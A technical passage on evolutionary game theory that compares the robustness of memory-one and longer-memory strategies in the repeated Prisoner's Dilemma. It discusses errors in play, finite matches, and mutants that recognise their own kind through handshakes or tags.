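Li and Kendall also designed MEM2, which switches between tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and ALLD according to the last two rounds. In a tournament of 19 strategies with matches averaging 50 rounds, it scored 3.05 per round, ahead of grim (2.80) and tit-for-tat (2.67), on a different payoff scale from the one used here. It also did best in evolutionary simulations that started with 20 copies each of five to ten of these strategies. The simulations had no mutation, so they measured success among a fixed set of competitors. MEM2 doesn't strictly have two rounds of memory either, because it defects permanently once it has switched to ALLD twice.

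Under Stewart and Plotkin's standard, a single successful mutant disqualifies a resident. Li and Kendall instead measure how often a strategy is a best reply across a range of opponents. The two standards can rank strategies in opposite orders. ALLD is a best reply to itself and to every opponent that ignores past moves, yet tit-for-tat can replace it. The generous resident (1, 0.44, 0.72, 0.16) is robust, but it is not a best reply to ALLC, which it fails to exploit, or to ALLD, with which it sometimes cooperates.

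Even where a good longer-memory strategy exists, players may not find it. Schmid and colleagues simulated pairs of players who try random strategies and tend to keep those that earn higher payoffs. With a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.3 and fairly strong selection, players who searched all memory-one strategies had an average payoff of 0.248, while their opponents, who searched only reactive strategies, averaged 0.288. Schmid and colleagues attribute such results to players discovering defecting strategies more quickly in the smaller space of reactive strategies.

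### Robust strategies that a memory-one survey misses

Not all robust strategies are memory-one, so the answer to question (b) is no. One counterexample is a small change to generous tit-for-tat. The resident cooperates in the first two rounds. After that, it cooperates if the opponent cooperated two rounds ago, and otherwise cooperates with probability 1/5.

Suppose a mutant defects in a fraction e of rounds. The resident then defects in a fraction 0.8e, whatever the order of the mutant's moves. The scores are

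s_XY = 3(1 − 0.8e) − (1 − e) = 2 − 1.4e

s_YX = 3(1 − e) − (1 − 0.8e) = 2 − 2.2e.

The mutant loses 7/11 (about 0.64) as much as the resident, which exceeds Stewart and Plotkin's threshold of 0.508 for a population of 100. Their calculation depends only on this ratio and on no mutant earning more than 2 with its own kind, so the resident is robust against mutants of any memory, under both weak and strong selection. Rare mistakes do little harm because each defection provokes only 0.8 further defections on average, so the retaliation dies out.

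This strategy belongs to a family that Glynatsi and colleagues obtain by extending ZD strategies to longer memories. The extension works because, averaged over a long match, a player's probability of cooperating in the next round equals their rate of cooperation two rounds ago, or any other fixed number of rounds ago.

In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (2016), Stewart and Plotkin describe many more cooperative strategies that resist every mutant, and find that longer memory increases the number of ways to stabilise cooperation. In the 2014 version, they extend their memory-one methods by adding imaginary "shadow" players to the game, each of whom copies what another player did one round earlier. With enough shadow players, the last round contains a record of the last m rounds, so a strategy with m rounds of memory becomes a memory-one strategy in a larger game.

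Some of the missing strategies also produce outcomes that the memory-one list lacks. Suppose a resident repeats a cycle of two rounds of cooperation and one of defection as long as the opponent's moves match its own, and defects forever after any mismatch. Two rounds of memory are enough to follow this rule. Two such residents playing each other each average (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 4/3 per round. None of Stewart and Plotkin's three main types of memory-one resident earns that score against its own kind.

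A mutant that departs from the schedule earns at most 0 against residents. Even if it earns 2 with its own kind, it scores at most 2 under the weak-selection criterion, while the resident scores at least 8/3. A mutant that keeps to the schedule with residents also keeps to it with other mutants, so it is neutral. A mutant that mixes the two behaviours at random does no better. The resident is therefore robust even though it earns less than 2 with its own kind. Stewart and Plotkin showed that this is impossible for memory-one residents in their model. The example requires error-free play, because a single mistake would leave two residents defecting forever.

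The answer to question (b) is therefore no. A correct list of robust memory-one strategies can still leave out robust strategies with longer memories.

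## Errors in play and games of limited length

The robust cooperative memory-one residents described so far earn 2 per round against their own kind only if nobody makes mistakes, or in the limit as the error rate approaches zero. Suppose instead that each intended move has a 1% chance of flipping, from cooperation to defection or the reverse.

### A generous resident that makes mistakes

A player who intends to cooperate with probability p now does so with probability 0.01 + 0.98p. The robust resident (1, 0.44, 0.72, 0.16) therefore behaves like (0.99, 0.4412, 0.7156, 0.1668).

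Its intended probability of cooperating is 0.16, plus 0.28 if it has just cooperated and 0.56 if its opponent has. If two residents each cooperate in a fraction x of rounds,

x = 0.01 + 0.98 × (0.16 + 0.84x), which gives x = 0.1668/0.1768, or about 0.943.

Each resident earns 2x, or about 1.89. Two ALLC players cooperate in 99% of rounds and earn 1.98, the most that any pair can average at this error rate. The residents earn less because an accidental defection provokes retaliation, which provokes more retaliation. When errors are rare, one accident leads to 6.25 defections, counting the accident itself.

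ALLC was a neutral mutant without errors. It now has an advantage:

| | Against ALLC | Against the resident |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC earns | 1.980 | 1.946 |
| Resident earns | 1.991 | 1.887 |

A lone ALLC player earns more than the residents, so the resident strategy fails the strong-selection test. It also fails under weak selection, by 581.3 to 571.0 in a population of 100. When σ is 1, ALLC takes over with probability 0.041, about four times the neutral probability.

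Stewart and Plotkin settle ambiguous matches by taking the limit as the error rate goes to zero. In that limit, the resident again earns 2 and ALLC is neutral. At any small fixed error rate, selection favours ALLC over this resident by an amount proportional to the error rate.

The cautious version of WSLS, (1, 0, 0, 0.3), does even worse. Two such players are slow to return to cooperation, because both must happen to cooperate in the same round. They average 1.59, and a WSLS mutant earns 1.74 against them.

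The other premises of Stewart and Plotkin's argument still hold. A memory-one strategy with errors is still a memory-one strategy, so the averaging theorem applies, and errors remove the dependence on opening moves. The upper limit on a mutant's score against its own kind falls from 2 to 1.98. Under strong selection, memory-one mutants therefore still suffice for testing a memory-one resident. WSLS passes this test because it earns 1.94 with its own kind and no opponent can earn more than that against it; ALLD, for example, earns 1.49.

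Under weak selection, however, no memory-one resident is robust against every mutant at a fixed error rate. With errors, all four outcomes keep occurring, so a memory-one player can earn the full 1.98 with its own kind only if it intends to cooperate after every outcome. That player is ALLC, which ALLD easily replaces. Any other memory-one resident earns less than 1.98 with its own kind, so selection would favour a mutant that could recognise other mutants, cooperate more with them, and play like the resident against residents.

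A strategy can score well against its own kind without a long memory, as ALLC does by always cooperating. It is harder to forgive accidents while still punishing deliberate defectors, because one round of history is not enough to tell them apart.

### Punishing for longer

Longer memory can make punishment last longer. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) studies the all-or-none strategies AON_k, which cooperate only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. AON_1 is WSLS.

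Suppose an opponent defects once against an AON_k player who is cooperating. The opponent gains C in that round. The AON_k player then defects for k rounds, and the opponent must also defect in all of them to restore cooperation. Each of these rounds pays 0 instead of B − C. The defection does not pay if

C ≤ k(B − C), or B/C ≥ (k + 1)/k.

WSLS needs a benefit-to-cost ratio (B/C) of at least 2, while AON_2 needs only 1.5. For example, when B = 1.6 and C = 1, mutual cooperation yields 0.6 per round. Without errors, ALLD averages more than that against WSLS (0.8) but less against AON_2 (0.53).

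A memory-one player can also punish for two rounds on average, by randomising. The strategy (1, 0, 0, 1/2) cooperates after half of all mutual defections, and (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) forgives a third of the opponent's defections. Both hold ALLD to exactly 0.53, and both meet Stewart and Plotkin's conditions for robustness under strong selection with vanishing errors. If the error rate is 1%, differences appear:

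| Resident (B = 1.6, C = 1) | Cooperation with own kind | Earns with own kind | ALLD earns against it | ALLC earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 97.1% | 0.582 | 0.790 | −0.190 |
| AON_2 | 95.2% | 0.571 | 0.525 | −0.944 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1/2) | 90.4% | 0.542 | 0.527 | −0.303 |
| (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | 97.1% | 0.583 | 0.539 | 0.584 |

The forgiving strategy in the last row cooperates more than AON_2 and still keeps ALLD at a disadvantage. However, it is vulnerable to ALLC, which earns slightly more than the residents when rare. Hilbe and colleagues warn that ALLC can spread among generous strategies and allow defectors to invade. AON_2, by contrast, exploits ALLC. After an accidental mismatch, AON_2 defects while ALLC goes on cooperating, so their moves keep differing and AON_2 rarely resumes cooperation.

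A WSLS mutant earns 0.5427 against the strategy (1, 0, 0, 1/2), slightly more than the residents' 0.5421. Changing the 1/2 to about 0.52 removes this advantage, but selection then favours a grim mutant, because it scores as well against residents as they do against each other, while residents earn a negative payoff against it.

When players make errors, only a deterministic strategy can do strictly better against itself than every mutant does against it. Errors make every outcome occur from time to time. A strategy that randomises after some outcome is a best reply to itself only if cooperating and defecting are equally good after that outcome. In that case, a mutant that differs only in always cooperating or always defecting there ties with the resident.

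Hilbe and colleagues checked all 65,536 deterministic two-round strategies at an error rate of 1% and found 11 cooperative ones that are strictly best replies to themselves at some benefit-to-cost ratio (B/C) between 1 and 10. WSLS is the only memory-one strategy among them, and it needs a ratio above 2.041, while AON_2 needs one above 1.526. So at B/C = 1.6, AON_2 is protected under strong selection in a way that no cooperative memory-one strategy is. Since AON_2 uses two rounds, a check against two-round mutants also covers mutants with longer memories, except those that depart from AON_2's behaviour in only a finite number of rounds, which are neutral in an infinite game.

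At B/C = 3, WSLS has the same kind of protection, and AON_2's extra round of memory only slows its recovery from errors.

The cost of longer punishment is easy to calculate. Two AON_k players always intend the same move, so their actual moves match if both or neither makes a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, this happens with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802, whatever they intend. They intend to cooperate if the last k rounds all matched, so their cooperation rate is

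0.01 + 0.98 × 0.9802^k.

Zhang, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas*, derive the general version of this formula. The rate falls to 72% when k is 16. They also had AON_k strategies with k from 1 to 50 compete, using different payoffs, and k = 16 was the most common in the long run. Players with smaller k were easier to exploit, and those with larger k cooperated too little with one another.

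Zhang and colleagues then designed a more tolerant strategy, ADCO. It begins cooperating after K matching rounds in a row, as an AON_K player does. After t more matching rounds, it forgives one mismatch, but it needs another t matching rounds before it forgives again. In simulations with 1,296 memory-one strategies, ADCO made up more than 99% of the population.

These simulations do not show that ADCO resists mutants with longer memories. A mutant that counts rounds can cooperate t times, defect once without punishment, and repeat. With B = 3 and C = 1 and no errors, it earns 1/(t + 1) more per round than the residents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such exploitation is possible and note that none of the competing strategies could carry it out.

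Errors can make this exploitation unprofitable. Each free defection gains the mutant 1 but uses up the resident's tolerance for t rounds. At a small error rate ε, an error occurs in that time with probability about 2εt and reduces the mutant's payoff by about 2K through lost cooperation. The mutant therefore loses on average if 4εtK exceeds about 1. At an error rate of 1%, this happens when K × t exceeds about 25.

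### Counting defections over the whole match

A player with unlimited memory can compare its entire record with its opponent's. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a strategy called CURE, which cooperates as long as the opponent's defections exceed its own by no more than a tolerance Δ. CURE therefore usually keeps cooperating after one accidental defection, but soon stops cooperating with a persistent defector.

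At an error rate of 1%, two CURE players with Δ = 1 cooperate in 98.7% of rounds and earn 1.973 each when B = 3 and C = 1. With Δ = 10, they earn 1.979, almost the maximum of 1.98. ALLD gains no lasting advantage from this tolerance, because a CURE player starts defecting after only a few rounds of being exploited.

Li and colleagues prove that CURE and its opponent earn the same long-run payoff, whatever the opponent does and at any error rate. In the donation game, the difference between two players' total payoffs is proportional to the difference between their numbers of defections, and CURE keeps the difference in defections small relative to the length of the match.

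This equality makes the robustness calculation simple. If s is the payoff that a mutant and a CURE resident each earn in their match, the weak-selection criterion becomes, for every population larger than two,

s_XX + s ≤ 2s_YY.

Without errors, s_YY is 2. Neither s_XX nor s can exceed 2, so CURE is robust against mutants of any memory length. At an error rate of 1%, both terms on the left can reach 1.98, and an ALLC mutant achieves this. CURE is therefore not exactly robust, but the mutant's advantage is at most 0.0066 per round when Δ is 1 and 0.0009 when Δ is 10. With Δ = 1, N = 100 and σ = 1, ALLC takes over with probability 0.012, compared with 0.041 for the generous memory-one resident.

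Li and colleagues also tested CURE as an invader that started at 0.1% of the population, with error rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It replaced six of nine resident strategies, including ALLD, tit-for-tat and a generous tit-for-tat. It did not spread among ALLC players, and at an error rate of 1% it could replace WSLS only if it started at about 49% of the population.

The value of the longer record depended on the payoffs. In simulations with memory-one competitors and payoffs of T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, CURE did best when the payoff for mutual cooperation was below 3.625. WSLS did best at 3.675 and above, and forgiving versions of tit-for-tat did best in the narrow range between.

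### Strategies that recover without being outscored

CURE never loses a match by a lasting margin. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) looked for "friendly rivals", strategies with a short, fixed memory that share this property and also return to full cooperation with copies of themselves as errors become rare. Among deterministic strategies, there are none with one round of memory, eight with two, and about seven trillion with three.

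Murase and Baek focus on CAPRI, a strategy that bases each move on the previous three rounds. If a player defects by mistake during mutual cooperation, the other defects once in return while the first cooperates, and then both resume cooperation. If both are stuck in mutual defection, an accidental cooperation by either player restarts cooperation. In nearly all other situations, CAPRI defects.

Their proof of robustness covers every population size and strength of selection. In the limit of rare errors, a friendly rival Y satisfies three inequalities against any mutant X: s_YY ≥ s_XX, s_YY ≥ s_XY and s_YX ≥ s_XY. The weak-selection criterion can be written as

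(N − 2)(2s_YY − s_XX − s_XY) + (N + 1)(s_YX − s_XY) ≥ 0,

and neither of its two terms can be negative.

This result extends to stronger selection. 1/ρ is a sum of N exponential terms, 1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 and so on, and the average of several exponentials is never less than the exponential of their average exponent. If the weak-selection criterion holds, that average exponent is at least zero, so the sum is at least N and ρ is at most 1/N. The argument applies to any resident, so the generous residents that meet Stewart and Plotkin's threshold keep every mutant's fixation probability at or below 1/N at every strength of selection, as long as errors are vanishingly rare.

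At a fixed error rate, recovery from a single accident is not enough, because a second accident may interrupt it. In CAPRI's case, another mistake during the next three rounds sends both players into mutual defection, where they stay until one of them cooperates by accident. For small error rates, following each possible pair of mistakes through CAPRI's rules gives an average of 8.5 defections per accidental defection:

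| Strategy playing its own kind | Defections per accidental defection, when errors are rare |
|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 |
| CURE with Δ = 1 | 1.33 |
| WSLS | 3 |
| AON_2 | 5 |
| (1, 0.44, 0.72, 0.16) | 6.25 |
| CAPRI | 8.5 |

A longer memory does not automatically make a strategy better at handling mistakes. CAPRI has an advantage because opponents never outscore it and because it exploits ALLC, which prevents ALLC from spreading by drift.

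In Murase and Baek's simulations, CAPRI was the most common single strategy at every error rate they tried. Its competitors responded only to the opponent's last move, so the simulations provide little evidence about mutants with longer memories. The proof covers those mutants, but only as the error rate approaches zero.

### When the match may end after any round

So far, we have assumed that matches never end. If a match instead continues after each round with probability δ, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The same mathematics applies to players who care less about later rounds.

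The averaging argument still works if each round is weighted by the chance that the match reaches it. Number the first round 0 and give round t the weight (1 − δ)δ^t, so that the weights add up to 1. The weighted frequency of an outcome o′ is then

v(o′) = (1 − δ) × v_0(o′) + δ × Σ_o v(o) × P(o′ | o),

where v_0(o′) is its probability in the first round. To replace a longer-memory player Y, keep Y's probability of cooperating in the first round and use the weighted frequencies to average its later responses. The equation has only one solution when δ is less than 1, so the replacement produces the same frequencies and scores. A single coin toss early in the match defeated the averaging recipe in the infinite game with tit-for-tat. It causes no trouble here, because early rounds keep some weight.

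First moves now affect payoffs, and this can weaken a resident. Let the resident (1, 0.44, 0.72, 0.16) open with cooperation, with no errors and matches of ten rounds on average (δ = 0.9). Against ALLD, it cooperates in a weighted fraction f of rounds, where

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.16 + 0.28f), which gives f = 0.326.

ALLD earns 0.98, compared with 0.67 in an infinite match.

Two mutants that recognise each other by an opening defection now lose a round of mutual cooperation, so they earn 1.8 each instead of 2. But the mutant gains more from the resident's cooperative opening than it loses by defecting against its own kind. In a population of 100, the weak-selection criterion gives 371.1 for the mutant and 359.1 for the resident, so selection favours the mutant. The resident withstands this mutant only if matches last about 13 rounds or more on average.

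Punishment also loses force when the match may end before it is complete. For AON_k, the condition that a single defection does not pay becomes

C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δ^k) × (B − C).

With B = 3 and C = 1, WSLS needs a δ of at least 0.5 and AON_2 needs at least 0.366. With B/C = 1.6, no δ is high enough for WSLS, while AON_2 needs a δ of at least 0.884, which means nearly nine rounds on average. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) derives the same thresholds for AON_2 by solving the opponent's decision problem.

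Discounting can also strengthen a resident, because a mutant that deviates in only a few rounds is no longer neutral. Hilbe and colleagues show that AON_k can then be evolutionarily stable if k is large enough and future payoffs matter enough.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, compared whole classes of strategies under weak selection and found that longer memory promotes cooperation more effectively as matches become longer. In short matches, players have too little history for the extra memory to help. They measured the amount of cooperation in a population, which does not identify which resident strategies are robust.

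### When everyone knows the last round

A fixed, known number of rounds causes a more serious problem. With a constant δ, the expected future is the same after every round that ends in the same outcome. In a match of exactly ten rounds, the number of rounds left also matters, and a memory-one player does not track it.

Suppose the resident is grim, opens with cooperation and makes no mistakes. A mutant that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns an average of 2.1 per round, while two residents earn 2 each. Defecting for the first time in round nine gives at most 1.9, and defecting earlier gives less.

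Each of these decisions follows mutual cooperation, so a memory-one mutant must defect with the same probability every time. Its first defection is therefore more likely to come in any given earlier round than in round ten, and its average gain is always negative. Under strong selection, Grim thus resists every memory-one mutant but loses to one that counts rounds. Weak selection also favours the counting mutant. Two such mutants earn 1.8 each, and a resident earns 1.7 against a mutant, so in a large population the criterion compares 1.8 + 4.2 = 6 for the mutant with 1.7 + 4 = 5.7 for the resident.

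## Mutants that recognise their own kind

Stewart and Plotkin's threshold allows for a mutant that exploits residents and still earns the full 2 per round with other mutants. To do both, the mutant has to tell its own kind from residents. It can use a tag that players see before the match begins, or a handshake, a particular pattern of opening moves.

### The secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, where a population can be stuck at one with a low payoff. Robson's mutant carries a signal that does not reduce its payoff, and checks each opponent for the same signal. Against opponents without the signal, the mutant plays the residents' strategy, so it does no worse than they do. With other signallers, it plays the stable strategy with the higher payoff, so the mutants do better than the residents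 as soon as two of them meet.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But Wiseman and Yilankaya point out in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* that handshakers, mutants that recognise one another by a signal, can still invade a population of defectors by cooperating with one another and defecting against everyone else. Sending the signal before each round lowers the handshakers' payoff.

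In a repeated game, mutants can recognise each other by their moves. Suppose a mutant cooperates in round one and defects in round two. If its opponent did the same, the mutant cooperates from then on, and otherwise it always defects. When two such mutants meet, each loses 2 points in round two compared with uninterrupted cooperation. Each averages 1.8 points per round in a match of ten rounds and 1.99 in a match of 200. In an infinite match the loss has no effect on the average, so s_XX is 2.

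Stewart and Plotkin's result covers this mutant, because the mutant uses only what happened in the current match. Compared with ALLD, recognition changes only s_XX, which still cannot exceed 2. The same is true of a tag, because the resident ignores it. Any generous ZD resident that meets the threshold therefore resists both tagged mutants and handshakers.

### What recognition adds against a generous resident

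Below the threshold, recognition can decide the outcome. Take a resident with χ = 0.4, such as (1, 0.45, 0.85, 0.3). Against ALLD it cooperates in 0.3/(1 − 0.45 + 0.3), or about 35%, of rounds. ALLD earns 1.06 and the resident earns −0.35. In a large population, the weak-selection criterion compares

- for ALLD: 0 + 2 × 1.06 = 2.12
- for the resident: −0.35 + 2 × 2 = 3.65

so selection does not favour ALLD. A handshaker treats residents just as badly but earns 2 with its own kind. Its side is 4.12, and selection favours it.

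The same change is not enough against the resident with χ = 0.6. The last column below gives the fixation probability in a population of 100 with σ = 0.01. For a neutral mutant, this probability would be 0.01.

| Resident | Mutant | Mutant's side | Resident's side | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ = 0.4 | ALLD | 2.12 | 3.65 | 0.0078 |
| χ = 0.4 | Handshaker | 4.12 | 3.65 | 0.0106 |
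| χ = 0.6 | ALLD | 1.33 | 3.78 | 0.0066 |
| χ = 0.6 | Handshaker | 3.33 | 3.78 | 0.0092 |

The handshaker's advantage over the resident with χ = 0.4 depends on weak selection. Recognition helps handshakers only when they meet each other. A lone handshaker gets 1.06 from each resident, while residents get 2 from one another, and handshakers earn less than residents until they make up two sevenths of a large population. With σ = 0.01, drift often brings them to that share. With σ = 1, their fixation probability in a population of 100 is about 1.5 in ten million.

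### Can a memory-one mutant do the same?

Stewart and Plotkin give no example of a memory-one mutant that earns close to 2 with its own kind while exploiting the resident, so their proof leaves open whether every resident below the threshold is vulnerable to some memory-one mutant. As already shown, the resident (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2) in a population of 100 is not. Other residents below the threshold are vulnerable, and χ alone does not determine which.

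How quickly the resident reacts, which the number φ controls, also matters. The resident (1, 0.89, 0.17, 0.06) also has χ = 0.4, but its φ is only 0.05, so it is slow to stop cooperating when exploited and slow to start again. The mutant here is (0.99, 0, 0, 1), which is WSLS except that it defects 1% of the time after mutual cooperation.

When two of these mutants meet, a defection lowers their payoffs only slightly, because both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. They average 1.94. When the mutant defects against the slow resident, the resident keeps cooperating for about nine rounds on average, then takes a long time to return to mutual cooperation. The mutant averages 1.72 and the resident 1.29. In a large population, the criterion gives 1.94 + 3.43 = 5.37 for the mutant and 1.29 + 4 = 5.29 for the resident, so selection favours the mutant, although it remembers only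 one round and cannot recognise other players.

The mutant benefits because two mutants repair a breakdown in two rounds by following the same rule, while the resident's slow recovery prolongs the breakdown. For any χ below 1/2, a large population of residents that react slowly enough is vulnerable to such a mutant.

It fails against faster residents. With χ = 0.4, making the mutant's defections rarer helps only if φ is below about 0.18, and the resident (1, 0.45, 0.85, 0.3) has a φ of 0.25. Some other memory-one mutant might still replace that resident. Stewart and Plotkin's argument doesn't settle whether one can, and the calculation here rules out only one family of mutants.

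### How much memory a handshake needs

A player who identifies opponents by the opening moves has to remember the result for the whole match. A mutant with limited memory could instead repeat the signal. For example, it could cooperate for m rounds, defect for one, and start over, as long as the opponent's moves match its own. After any mismatch, it would defect forever. Without errors, m rounds of memory are enough to follow this rule, because the last m outcomes show whether the next defection is due.

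Two mutants repeat the signal every m + 1 rounds and each lose 2 points when they do, so each earns an average of 2 − 2/(m + 1) per round. A resident cooperates when the first signal is due, and from then on the mutant defects against it, as ALLD would.

Against any resident with χ = 0.4 in a large population, four rounds of memory are sufficient. The mutants then earn 1.6 with their own kind, and their side of the criterion is 3.72, compared with 3.65 for the resident. With three rounds they earn 1.5 and just fail, at 3.62. As χ approaches the threshold, the mutants can afford to waste less and less time on signalling:

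| Resident's χ | Rounds of memory needed with this signal |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 8 |
| 0.49 | 43 |

A better-designed signal might need less memory, but the table shows why no short list of mutants can safely replace setting s_XX to 2. A resident can resist a mutant that repeats its signal every ninth round and still be invaded by one that signals every fiftieth.

These mutants are also vulnerable to errors. If one of them defects by accident during the cooperative phase, both defect forever. A one-time handshake followed by unconditional cooperation is less vulnerable, but errors can still disrupt the handshake. With a 1% error rate per move and a two-round handshake, about 4% of matches between mutants begin with at least one wrong move.

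### Zero-determinant players with tags

Adami and Hintze turned to recognition because ordinary ZD strategies do badly against themselves. Extortionate strategies never cooperate after mutual defection, so two extortioners end up defecting and earn the mutual-defection payoff, which is 0 here. ALLC earns 8/7 against the extortioner (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0), which is less than the extortioner earns in that match but more than extortioners earn from one another, so ALLC can invade. In a large population, it spreads until it makes up 80% of the players, where the two strategies earn the same.

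Adami and Hintze worked mainly with the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01). With payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, it holds every opponent to 2, including other equalizers. When it plays WSLS, it gets about 2.45 and WSLS gets 2. But two WSLS players earn 3 each, and in a large population WSLS drove out the equalizer even when equalizers started with 90% of the players.

When Adami and Hintze let strategies mutate as well, populations of 1,024 players that started with the equalizer evolved into a forgiving cooperator that cooperates after 42% of mutual defections. Without mutation, the equalizer would have beaten this cooperator, though only by 2.125 to 2.11. Most mutants of a ZD strategy are not ZD strategies, so the equalizer's descendants kept losing its defining property.

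A tag removes the weakness in self-play. Adami and Hintze gave the equalizer a tag, so that it cooperates with its own kind and plays the equalizer strategy against everyone else:

| | Against the tagged equalizer | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged equalizer earns | 3 | 0.75 |
| ALLD earns | 2 | 1 |

An untagged equalizer loses to ALLD at every frequency, but the tag lets it win once it makes up more than 20% of the population. This threshold is below one third, so by the one-third law weak selection favours a single tagged equalizer replacing ALLD.

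They then gave the opponent its own tag. This "conditional defector" cooperates with other conditional defectors and defects against the tagged equalizer. It earns 3 with its own kind, whereas ALLD earned 1, and the tagged equalizer must now make up more than 69% of the population to win.

The conditional defector outscores the tagged equalizer once it makes up more than about 31% of the population, which is just under one third. Weak selection therefore favours a single conditional defector to replace a population of tagged equalizers, by 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 to 0.75 + 2 × 3 = 6.75. When both strategies can recognise their own kind, the one that treats outsiders more harshly has the advantage. The equalizer's control over its opponent's score doesn't help it here, because it guarantees the conditional defector 2 points a round.

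Adami and Hintze also argue that recognising an opponent by its moves takes more than one round of history, so a longer memory can be an advantage in a population even though it gives none against a single memory-one player. This does not contradict Press and Dyson's theorem, which does not cover a match between two handshakers.

### Faking the signal

If players cooperate with anyone who gives the right signal, a mutant can give the signal and then defect. Against handshakers who cooperate unconditionally after the opening, the imitator earns 3 per round and they earn −1. Under the weak-selection criterion for a large population, the imitator scores 0 + 6 = 6 and the handshakers score −1 + 4 = 3, so selection favours the imitator. The imitators then defect against each other, which returns the population to where it was before the handshake appeared.

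Adami and Hintze therefore expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived. Players whose tag has been copied would have to agree on a new one, and the mimics could copy that too. Adami and Hintze compare this to the arms races between hosts and parasites. Wiseman and Yilankaya's model allows for imitation, but in the published version of their paper they show that the population still cooperates for a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

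In a repeated game, unlike a single round, a handshaker can keep watching after the opening and withdraw cooperation at the first defection. An imitator that gives the signal and later defects gains one extra point in one round and earns at most 0 from then on. Imitators do well only if they keep cooperating after the signal, and those imitators are neutral. In an infinite game without errors, a resident that does this is robust against every mutant, whatever the mutant's memory. A mutant that fails the handshake earns at most 0 from the resident, which is too little even if it earns 2 with its own kind.

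Neutral imitators that don't check the signal or punish defectors can still spread by drift and allow defectors to invade, as ALLC can among generous tit-for-tat players.

UC Irvine's *The Coevolution of Recognition and Social Behavior* (2016) summarises Forber's model, in which the ability to recognise others evolves together with behaviour. The ability deteriorates when players use it to decide whom to help, but it can evolve and remain stable when they use it to decide whom to harm. In a game with both options, harm can stabilise recognition first, and conditional helping can follow. It isn't obvious which case a handshaker in the donation game belongs to, because it helps its own kind but defects against others, which withholds a benefit but inflicts no loss.

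### Handshakes that nobody designed

Knight and colleagues ran the largest test of these ideas, comparing 164 strategies from an open-source library. Of these, 29 had one round of memory and 88 had unlimited memory. The strategies competed in populations of 2 to 14 players, in matches of 200 rounds. Players reproduced in proportion to their total payoffs, and there was no mutation, so each population ended up with a single strategy. Knight and colleagues ran this process 1,000 times for each pair of strategies, population size and starting mixture.

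They scored each strategy in two ways. As an invader, it started as one player among N − 1 opponents. As a resister, it started with N − 1 players and faced one invader. The ranks for populations of 14 are:

| Strategy | Opening handshake | Rank as invader | Rank as resister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | CD | 23 | 1 |
| TF1 | CCD | 46 | 2 |
| TF2 | CDD | 30 | 3 |
| TF3 | none | 16 | 13 |
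| Generous ZD (ZD-GTFT-2) | none | 70 | 68 |
| ALLD | none | 101 | 102 |
| Extortionate ZD (ZD-Extort-4) | none | 145 | 117 |

The three best resisters all use a handshake. Collective Strategy has one by design. It cooperates with any opponent that matches its opening, but defects forever if that opponent later defects.

TF1 and TF2 acquired their recognition signals in training. Both are finite-state machines, with a fixed set of internal states and rules for moving between them. Knight and colleagues varied the rules at random and kept the versions most likely to take over when they started with half the population. They did not program the algorithm to look for a signal. But starting with half the population favours strategies that do well with their own kind, and one or two early defections achieved this at little loss of payoff.

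Knight and colleagues conclude that this training goal caused the handshakes, because machines trained to maximise their payoff against many opponents did not develop any. That seems plausible, but TF3 had the same goal and has no handshake. Unlike TF1 and TF2, it was trained with a 1% error rate. It also used a smaller population and half as many states, so three machines are too few to tell whether errors made the difference.

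The best invaders were mostly cooperative strategies that never defect first. The top one, Evolved FSM 16, is a finite-state machine trained for tournaments. A single copy took over a population of 14 with an average probability of 0.21, about three times the neutral value of 1/14. A lone handshaker has no partner to recognise, and its opening defection triggers retaliation from opponents that would otherwise have cooperated. Collective Strategy was the best invader in populations of two and three but fell to 23rd as populations grew, while ALLD fell from second to 101st.

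Among memory-one strategies, the best resister was grim. When Knight and colleagues trained memory-one strategies specifically for this process, they usually got grim again. They suggest that grim has a kind of handshake too, since it requires its opponent to cooperate every time. The best memory-one invader, roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), ranked tenth in populations of 14. It cooperates about half the time after being exploited, but never after exploiting an opponent.

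Grim's average chance of repelling an invader was 0.959, compared with 0.998 for Collective Strategy. Grim's lowest result and its median were both 0.921, close to the 13/14 (0.929) expected against a neutral invader. Many of its opponents never defect first, so grim cooperates with them throughout and they can replace it only by chance. Collective Strategy defects against those same opponents because they fail its handshake. Much of its lead therefore comes from putting invaders at a disadvantage when they would be neutral against grim. This helps in a population with drift, but evolutionary robustness does not require it, because a robust strategy can still be replaced by a neutral one.

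The generous ZD strategies rank low in Knight and colleagues' results, which they say do not agree with Stewart and Plotkin's claim that ZD strategies are effective in larger populations. They attribute the difference to match length, since Stewart and Plotkin assume infinitely many rounds. With 200 rounds, though, the opening makes little difference. A resident with χ = 0.6 that opens with cooperation gives ALLD only about one more cooperative move than expected from the long-run average.

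Other differences matter more. The two generous ZD strategies in the collection both have χ = 0.5. In a population of 14, the threshold is 15/27, or about 0.56, so the theorem does not imply that they are robust. Selection was also not weak, because a player who earns twice as much in this process reproduces twice as often. By contrast, when σ is 0.01, a one-point lead changes the odds of copying by only about 1%. Finally, a rank based on the average result against 163 opponents doesn't show whether any one of them had a fixation probability above 1/N.

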